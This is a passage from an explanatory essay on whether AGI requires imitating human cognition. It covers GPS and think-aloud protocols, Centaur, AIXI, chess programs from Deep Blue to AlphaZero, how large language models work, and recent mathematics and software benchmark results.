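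| Sets the goal of applying rule 7, which needs an "or" in each half. Uses rule 6 on the left half, then on the right. | Looks for a way to remove the horseshoes. Proposes rule 6 on both halves, and then perhaps rule 7. |
| Has (~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q). Cannot apply rule 7, because one half has ~R and the other has R. | Has the same string, and remarks that rule 7 almost fits but one R has the wrong sign. |
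| Uses rule 6 on the right half again to change the sign. This gives (~R ∨ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q). | Says that rule 6 "should have" been used only on the left half, goes back, and gets the same string. |
| Cannot apply rule 7 because of the horseshoe. Removing it would repeat an earlier goal, so GPS gives up on this line. | Starts to apply rule 7, notices the horseshoe, looks through the rules for another way to change the sign, and gets lost. |

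Neither GPS nor the student had solved the problem by the end of this passage, although it has a short solution. R ⊃ ~P means the same as P ⊃ ~R, which combines with ~R ⊃ Q to give P ⊃ Q, another way of writing the target. Both considered dropping half the string, then pursued rule 7 and were blocked by the same sign. Such similar failures are much better evidence of a shared process than two correct answers would be, because a problem may have only one right answer but can usually be gotten wrong in many ways.

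The records differ in five places, though. GPS tried rule 8 on each half in turn and inspected the results, while the student rejected both options at once without writing anything down. GPS set the goal of using rule 7 before it removed any horseshoes, whereas the student talked about the horseshoes first, though the student may already have had rule 7 in mind. The student applied rule 6 to both halves together, while GPS applied it to one at a time. At the end the student looked through the list of rules, which GPS did not need to do because its programmers had given it a table showing which features each rule changes.

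The most serious mismatch is the student's "should have." GPS arrived at the same string by undoing part of its own work while trying to change a sign. The student judged an earlier step to be a mistake and replaced it with a better one. GPS had no equivalent process. To match the student, a program would need to keep a record of its past choices and work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

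### From the same steps to the same process

Newell and Simon warned that they had compared GPS with only one subject, and that a program has many adjustable parts. A programmer who can freely change the list of differences, their order of importance and the table of rules can probably make a program follow almost any single protocol. A more demanding test would set all of these from one person's first few problems and then check whether the program predicts what that person does on the next one.

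Even a good match between a program's steps and a person's may reveal more about the problem than about the solver. In one puzzle that Simon and Newell studied, people replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a different digit so that the sum is correct, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and trying them all at five a minute would take about 50 days. Many people solve it in ten minutes or less, and they find the digits in roughly the same order. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the column O + E = O, E must be 9, since 0 is taken. Then A + A plus any carry must end in 9, so A is 4 and the carry is 1. Similar reasoning gives R, L and G, which leaves 6, 3 and 2 for N, B and O.

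Any solver that starts with the most restricted columns will follow much the same order, whatever it is made of. Simon and Newell themselves wrote that the better people adapt to a task, the more the task determines what they do, and the less their behaviour reveals about how they work inside. Their inner workings show when a task pushes them to their limits. Chess players tend to follow one line of moves for a while and then return to the starting position. Keeping a list of promising positions and jumping between them, as one of the group's chess programs did, would be more efficient. Simon and Newell attributed the human habit to a short-term memory that holds only about seven symbols, and to the 5 to 10 seconds it takes to store a symbol for longer. An inefficiency that follows from a known limit is better evidence of how people solve problems than a sensible step that any solver would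 take.

The theory was also incomplete, because a programmer had to describe each problem to GPS before it could start. Simon and Newell used an example to show how much the description can matter. A tennis club wants to arrange a knockout tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. Searching through all the possible pairings is hopeless. But each match eliminates one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so there will be 108 matches however the club arranges them. Describing the problem this way makes the search unnecessary. Simon and Newell said they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people find such descriptions.

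### The physical symbol system hypothesis and Dreyfus's objection

In a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon made a much more general claim, which they called the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system, such as an ordinary computer, is a device that stores symbols, combines them into larger structures and makes new structures out of old ones. According to the hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If this is true, a suitably programmed computer could be generally intelligent without any model of neurons. The hypothesis also implies that anything with general intelligence, including a person, is a physical symbol system.

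The Logic Theorist and GPS support the claim of sufficiency for a few well-defined kinds of problem. They provide little evidence for necessity, because building one sort of intelligent system doesn't show that every other sort would fail. To support necessity, Newell and Simon relied on evidence that people think by manipulating symbols, which came from comparisons like the one with the student.

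The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected those comparisons in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought Newell and Simon had no good reason to treat mismatches like the "should have" as small errors in an otherwise correct theory. He also argued that skilled thinking is not rule-following. In his view, beginners follow rules but leave them behind as they improve. A strong chess player, for example, first notices that some part of the board looks weak or threatening, and only then starts checking moves one by one.

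This criticism applies especially to the logic experiment. A student working with unfamiliar rules is a beginner, and thinking aloud records only what a person can put into words. Simon answered that an expert's intuition consists of recognising patterns learned through long practice, and that a program could do this too. He may be right, but GPS did not do it, so at best it modelled how novices approach formal puzzles.

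Dreyfus's objection is less of a problem for artificial neural networks, which can become skilled without anyone stating the rules. It is also an objection to a theory of human thought, so even if he was right about chess players, showing that a machine could not become just as good by following rules would take a separate argument.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) modeled human thinking using a large amount of data instead of proposing the steps it follows. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they introduced Centaur, a large language model trained to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. They collected 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. In one type of experiment, for example, the text describes a small white triangle, the category a participant put it in,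 and the correct category. The text continues through the participant's later trials, and the model has to predict each answer.

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They then trained the added parameters on the new data, counting only errors in predicting the participants' responses. This fine-tuning took about five days on one graphics processor.

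The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is −ln p for a single choice, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually chose. Lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. This means the models typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

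Centaur also did well on some experiments not in its training data. One was a familiar task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. In another, people chose among three options, while the closest training experiments had offered two. A third used logical reasoning questions based on a law school entrance test, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. On those questions Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. The psychologists' models could not be compared there because none was built to carry over to such a different task.

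In another test, participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about the artificial player, and human participants in the original study showed the same pattern. So Centaur had learned something specific to human behaviour. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did, although Centaur had never been trained on brain data.

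### The dispute over what Centaur explains

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think. The paper compares it with Soar and ACT-R, two programs in the tradition of Newell and Simon that specify how memory, learning and choice work. Theories of that kind rule out some patterns, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, or memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. The paper also notes that Centaur stops learning after training and does not specify how long any mental process takes.

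They add that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, which recalls Newell and Simon's own worry about adjustable parts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Binz and colleagues adjusted only the new parameters, about ten per choice, and tested the result on people whose choices weren't in the training data. Those tests guard well against a model that merely memorises its data, but they can't show that it reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices.

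Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for differences between Centaur and people outside the usual range of the experiments. They found considerable differences in short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Simon and Newell thought these kinds of limits would reveal a mechanism. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it. Both findings could be true, since a model can track which choices people find hard without sharing the limits that make them hard.

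Other critics suspected that Centaur took a shortcut by ignoring the task and predicting each choice from earlier ones, since people often repeat themselves or alternate between options. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with eight smaller models they trained on the same data. On a scale where 1 is full performance and 0 is guessing, the models still scored 0.84 without the instructions, averaged over 27 experiments. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape", the score fell below guessing, to −0.12. With only the earlier choices, it was −0.26. The models therefore needed the content of the task, which makes a simple shortcut an unlikely explanation for Centaur's results too.

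Even so, Oh and Gobet agree with Orr and colleagues that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". Another of their results supports this. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in the familiar experiments, though larger models were better on unfamiliar ones. If networks of such different sizes can predict equally well, their predictions alone can hardly reveal what happens inside any of them, let alone inside a person.

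Prediction can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original study's theories but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore combined the two parts of the rule in a weighted average, which fitted as well as Centaur and was easy to understand. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends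 this approach by using Centaur in place of human participants while AI agents develop theories, some of which also hold for real people.

Centaur simulates human choices in the sense brain modellers use, because it is designed to match outputs. GPS was meant to match the steps as well. An AGI might not need to match either. Centaur scores better when it predicts people's mistakes, but a machine running a laboratory would do better to avoid making them. The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs are valid whether or not its steps resembled a person's, so they show that one narrow kind of reasoning can be done without neurons.

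These projects leave open whether the same is true of intelligence in general. Newell and Simon had to decide how GPS would represent each problem, and Binz and colleagues turned all 160 experiments into text by hand. A generally intelligent machine would have to work out what the problem was in a situation that nobody had prepared for it.

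## The view that any mechanism that solves the problem will do

McCarthy asked only that a program solve the problem, whereas Newell and Simon wanted programs that went through the same steps as a person. McCarthy defined intelligence by the achievement of goals, so on his view a program is intelligent to the extent that its computing, of whatever kind, helps it achieve its goals. Researchers are therefore free to use methods that nobody has observed in people, or that need far more computing than a person could do.

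McCarthy pointed out that people and computers find different things hard. Repeating a long string of digits is hard for a child but easy for even the weakest computer. Programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers, yet lacked others that two-year-olds have. He argued that this was because a program has only the abilities its designers understand well enough to write down. He thought AI could very likely benefit from organising its mechanisms differently from the human mind, and doubted anyone was serious about imitating all of the mind's peculiarities.

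But he did not think all solutions were equally good. When computers needed a huge amount of computation to do a task as well as people do, he took this as proof that the programmers didn't understand the mechanisms needed to do it efficiently. A program that uses brute force has still solved the problem, but a better method probably exists. Human performance is evidence for such a method, which need not be the one people use. This inference depends on how one counts the computation people do, since a person may consciously consider only a few possibilities while billions of neurons do work that the person never notices.

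### Birds and aircraft

The best-known argument for this position compares intelligence with flight. Birds and aeroplanes both stay up because their wings push air downwards, and both need a way to control their balance and direction. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds twist the tips of their wings to steady themselves, and he and his brother built wings that a pilot could twist with wires. Flapping gives a bird both lift and thrust, but the brothers used propellers for thrust. They followed the English engineer George Cayley, who had proposed a century earlier that a fixed wing should provide the lift and something else the thrust.

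Engineers could separate what mattered from what didn't because they had a theory of lift. In its modern form it is

L = ½ · ρ · v² · S · C

L is the lift, ρ the air density, v the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. At half the speed, a wing needs four times the area to carry the same weight. An engineer can use the equation without knowing anything about feathers, and can measure C in a wind tunnel, as the Wrights did.

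Nobody has an equation like this for working out which features of a brain engineers can leave out. Flight also had an agreed test, which the Wrights' machine met on 17 December 1903 when it carried a man off level ground under its own power, staying up for 59 seconds on its longest flight, but people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

Aerodynamic theory was still incomplete in 1903, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The Wrights found that a constant in the standard formula was about 50% too high, and they succeeded by combining a partial theory with careful measurement. Whether engineers have matched birds also depends on how finely one describes what birds do, a point Bechtel and Mundale made about mental states. Balloons had carried people since 1783 without imitating birds, but they drifted with the wind, and airliners still cannot land on a branch. The history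 of flight shows that engineers don't always have to copy nature's mechanism to get its result, but intelligence could still be a case where they do.

### A definition of intelligence that mentions no brain

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence with an equation. They condensed many informal definitions into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent repeatedly acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent learns its goal from the rewards, much as a dog learns from treats a trick that its trainer cannot explain to it. The agent can be anything that takes in and gives out information, including a person pressing keys.

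An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe, including any randomness in its behaviour, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter defend it with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. On an intelligence test, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. People consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

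### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each q is a program that might describe how the world works. U is a universal computer that runs it. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, the program produces observations o and rewards r. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything that has happened so far. A program's length is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight.
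- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until m, the last step of AIXI's life.
- Each Σ(or) adds up the possible observations and rewards, weighted by how likely they are, and each max picks the best action. The two alternate because AIXI will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- The "arg max" at the start selects the action that comes out best.

Suppose the world is a machine with two buttons, and only two programs could describe it. Under both programs, the left button always gives a reward of ½. The right button never gives a reward under the 3-bit program, but always gives a reward of 1 under the 5-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns a probability of 80% to the 3-bit program and 20% to the 5-bit program.

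With three presses left, always pressing the left button earns 1.5. Starting with the right button has a 20% chance of earning 3. If the first press earns nothing, AIXI rules out the 5-bit program because it no longer matches the history, then presses the left button twice to earn 1. Starting with the right button therefore earns 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 on average, so AIXI presses left. With five presses left, the left button earns 2.5, but trying the right one first earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 on average. AIXI therefore tries the right button, although the formula contains no separate rule for when to experiment.

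### Why AIXI settles less than it seems to

In Marr's terms, AIXI is a top-level description. It specifies what an ideal agent should compute, but an engineer would still need an algorithm, and no algorithm can compute it exactly. AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the right output.

A program can approach some uncomputable quantities by repeatedly improving its guess. Hutter thought AIXI's actions were of this kind, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the actions of the standard version with an unlimited future are not. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and determining whether they tie is too hard. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can avoid that problem, and with a second change to the definition,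 a program can approach its choices. Even then, nobody can know how long the program must run before its answer is good.

Hutter also designed a bounded version, AIXItl. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes it as running every program below a certain length for a limited time at each step, then following the one that can prove the best result. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. A computer that did 10¹⁸ operations a second and used only one on each program would take about 40,000 years to choose an action.

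The same paper presents an approximation that needs much less computing, which considers a restricted set of models and samples possible futures. The approximation learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of the arcade game Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. In Pacman it learned to find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls approximations of AIXI impractical, though it takes them as a sign that more computing and data would improve an agent's score if someone had the right algorithm.

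The definition has a problem that faster computers would not solve. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the 5-bit program in the example took 30 bits in another language, AIXI would not try the right button unless it had more than 134 million presses left, even if that button really did give double the reward. Pressing the left button would never reveal the mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of universal computer can make AIXI behave very badly, and conclude that scores on the Legg-Hutter measure are "entirely subjective". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but acknowledges that AIXI may never come to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*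 (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The score also doesn't measure AGI as people usually mean it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would do much better on it than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. An AGI has to do the tasks people can do, which are a tiny and unusual selection from all computable environments.

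AIXI shows that a precise description of general intelligence need not mention neurons. But the claim that AGI requires simulating a brain is about machines that people could build. Someone who holds it can accept every theorem about AIXI and still argue that copying the brain is the only practical way to approximate AIXI. Engineers need working programs to answer that argument, and for decades the most studied ones played chess.

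### How people choose a chess move

McCarthy quotes the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. Chess is useful here because psychologists have studied how people play it and engineers have built programs that play it in very different ways.

Between 1938 and 1943 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) compares five grandmasters with five experts. The grandmasters mentioned 35 possible moves on average, counting both sides' moves, in just under ten minutes. The experts mentioned 31 in just under thirteen. At their deepest, both groups looked about seven turns ahead. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have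 won the game, while none of the five experts did.

De Groot thought the grandmasters were better because they saw at once what mattered in a position. To test this, he showed four players positions for 2 to 15 seconds each and asked them to reproduce the board. Max Euwe, a former world champion, and de Groot himself, a master, both scored 93%. An expert scored 68% and a weaker player 51%. Four people is a very small sample, but the players' reports show what the stronger ones were doing. They remembered groups of pieces that worked together and filled in details by reasoning. Once, the experimenter put a pawn where a black bishop should have been, and de Groot searched the board for the missing bishop because he couldn't believe that Black would be a piece down in such a position.

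In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the first experiment with 48 Swiss players and found that skill affects search more than de Groot had thought. Masters looked 5 turns ahead on average, and the weakest group 2.9. Masters were also more selective, considering about 3 different first moves, while players two levels below them considered 6 or 7. But even masters examined only 58 positions on average, and no player examined more than 177. *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*, a later replication with 22 players, found that the strongest players searched faster than the others, and that all of them searched faster than players in earlier studies.

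### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It searched about 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, that comes to 36 billion positions, roughly a billion times as many as de Groot's grandmasters mentioned.

Programs of this kind look at a move, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, then score the position at the end of each line on features that experts have chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Alpha-beta pruning lets them skip much of this search. Suppose the program has found that its first candidate move leaves it slightly ahead whatever the opponent does. It then looks at a second candidate and finds a reply that wins a knight for the opponent. It can drop the second move without looking at any other replies, since the opponent would choose one at least as damaging.

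Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess at the highest level without choosing moves in anything like the way a grandmaster does. McCarthy thought that chess programs used large amounts of computation to make up for mechanisms they lacked. People divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, whereas programs treated the board as a whole. He thought Go exposed this weakness, because Go programs were still very bad in 2007 despite considerable effort. He also complained that competition had taken over from science in computer chess, and compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies to race.

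### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a search with judgement that it learns by playing against itself. In Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the program starts with the rules and a neural network with random weights. The network takes in a position and gives out p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search follows moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

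(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64, and training raises the prediction. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises that probability too. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better training targets.

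AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

| Player | Positions or moves considered per minute | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | about 4, counting moves mentioned aloud | Years of play and study |
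| Deep Blue | about 12 billion | Features and weights that people designed and tuned |
| AlphaZero | about 5 million | Games against itself |

Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably" more like a human's. It is more human-like than Stockfish's, because AlphaZero, like a grandmaster, uses judgement from experience to ignore most of the possibilities. But it still looks at more than a million times as many positions per minute as a grandmaster mentions. It also runs a neural network on each one, so searching fewer positions than Stockfish does not necessarily mean doing less arithmetic. AlphaZero needs far more practice than a person, too. Its training used about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would see about 15 million.

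AlphaZero also undermines part of McCarthy's argument. He expected programs to improve once researchers understood the missing mechanisms. But AlphaZero beat the strongest earlier version of DeepMind's Go program that it faced, by 60 games to 40, without being told to divide the board into parts. It may have learned to do something similar, but its designers did not need to know whether it had. This supports his main position, that any mechanism will do, more strongly than he expected, because engineers can sometimes produce a mechanism they could not have written down.

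### Does success in a game carry over?

Chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear result, and most of life has none of these. Legg and Hutter themselves use Deep Blue as an example of narrow ability. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. By their measure, Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because the simple program can learn a little in almost any environment.

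AlphaZero is a partial answer. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board on the other side. If the rules changed, AlphaZero's designers could give it the new ones and train it again. The training method is general, but it produces a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess cannot play shogi at all. Kasparov would apply most of what he knew to chess with new rules and play it reasonably well on the first day.

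The training method also requires playing millions of games in which the rules decide the result. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves without a built-in copy of the rules, but it still needed the practice games and the score. Outside games, people have to supply much more. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program from 1974 that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits, it did better than medical students and practising doctors. It represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals, death or events happening in time, so it relied on its users' common sense. Training something like AlphaZero to run a hospital ward would require a simulation of the ward accurate enough to practise on and a score that measured how good the care was.

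## What AI systems unlike the brain can and cannot do

MYCIN contained nothing about patients, hospitals or death because its programmers would have had to write that knowledge in by hand. Large language models (LLMs) get such background knowledge from existing text. One LLM can discuss a patient, a chess position and a train timetable, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. This breadth makes LLMs the best test so far of whether a machine can be generally intelligent without simulating a brain.

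### How a large language model works

An LLM handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At first the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. The network, a transformer, then uses an operation called attention to adjust the vector to its context.

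For each token, the network multiplies the current vector by learned weights to get three new ones. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information the token needs, the key describes what it can offer to others, and the value is the information itself. Attention combines them as follows:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ compares queries with keys and gives a high score where they match. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the keys have many entries. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

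Take the text "the cat slept", with each word as one token and d equal to 4. Suppose the query for "slept" gives these scores:

| Word | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| cat | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| slept | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The result for "slept" is 0.09 times the value of "the", plus 0.67 times the value of "cat", plus 0.24 times its own value. The network adds this result to the vector for "slept", which now carries information about who slept. "Cat" receives nothing from "slept" because the network blocks information from later tokens. Without this block, the network could look up the word it is supposed to predict.

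An LLM does many of these operations side by side, passes the results through ordinary layers of artificial neurons, and repeats the process dozens of times. The last vector gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Engineers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Binz and colleagues used the same score for Centaur. If the text says "the cat slept", the penalty for predicting "slept" is 1.61 if the network gave it a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Learning grammar alone doesn't get the penalty very low. In a physics textbook, for example, the number after the last equals sign is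 hard to predict without doing the calculation.

Companies then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model, the LLM makes several attempts at one problem. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then a score:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

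If two of eight attempts are right, and right attempts count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, and nobody has to show the model a solution.

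In these attempts, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it must give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, it has to do the whole calculation in one pass. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each step is easy, and it can use the written results in later steps. Training rewards any writing that leads to right answers, and models trained this way often check their work or go back and try another method. An LLM becomes an agent when a program lets it run commands, read the results and continue.

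### How LLMs differ from brains

| | Brain | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Spikes, whose timing can matter | Decimal numbers, worked out layer by layer |
| Connections after training | Synapses keep changing with experience | Weights normally stay fixed |
| Learning | Changes at each synapse that depend on nearby activity and on chemicals such as dopamine | Exact error signals that travel backwards through the network |
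| Recent past | A short-term memory that holds a few items | An exact record of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens |

LLMs also learn from far more text than any person reads. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 4 billion words in 80 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 2,500 times as many as the person would read.

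An LLM uses adjustable connections, an idea taken from the brain, but its designers did not model any neuron or known brain circuit, so it is not a brain emulation.

### Mathematics and physics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Anthropic's LLM, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a known estimate by much more than √x. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

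The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or following its argument.

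Alpöge wrote that he discovered the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. In an earlier attempt described by Anthropic, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new related result. The proof therefore doesn't show that an LLM can plan and finish such a project without a mathematician. But it does make Penrose's position harder to defend, because everything Claude contributed was the output of an algorithm.

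Tests with a fixed set of problems give a better idea of what a model can do unaided. Tier 4, the top level of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level math problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38% on the original version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. There was no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld.

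*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. In one, the solver has to calculate a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole. The published calculation covers only five dimensions, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. A world expert could do a typical problem in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with access to the web, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem, and 46 without access. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the specialists' own solutions.

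These problems need known techniques, whereas famous open problems may need new ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that specialists would care about. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the others scored zero. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model had to write its proof in Lean and might find an argument that it couldn't formalise within the budget. But the test counts failed attempts, which announcements of solved problems leave out.

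### Long software tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in software by the length of the tasks that agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time human experts take on tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 196 days. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against taking the number literally. The tests include few very long tasks, and researchers have often guessed how long people would need for those.

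These tests are largely too easy for later models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

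AI systems have done less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the two best models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Learning that lasts

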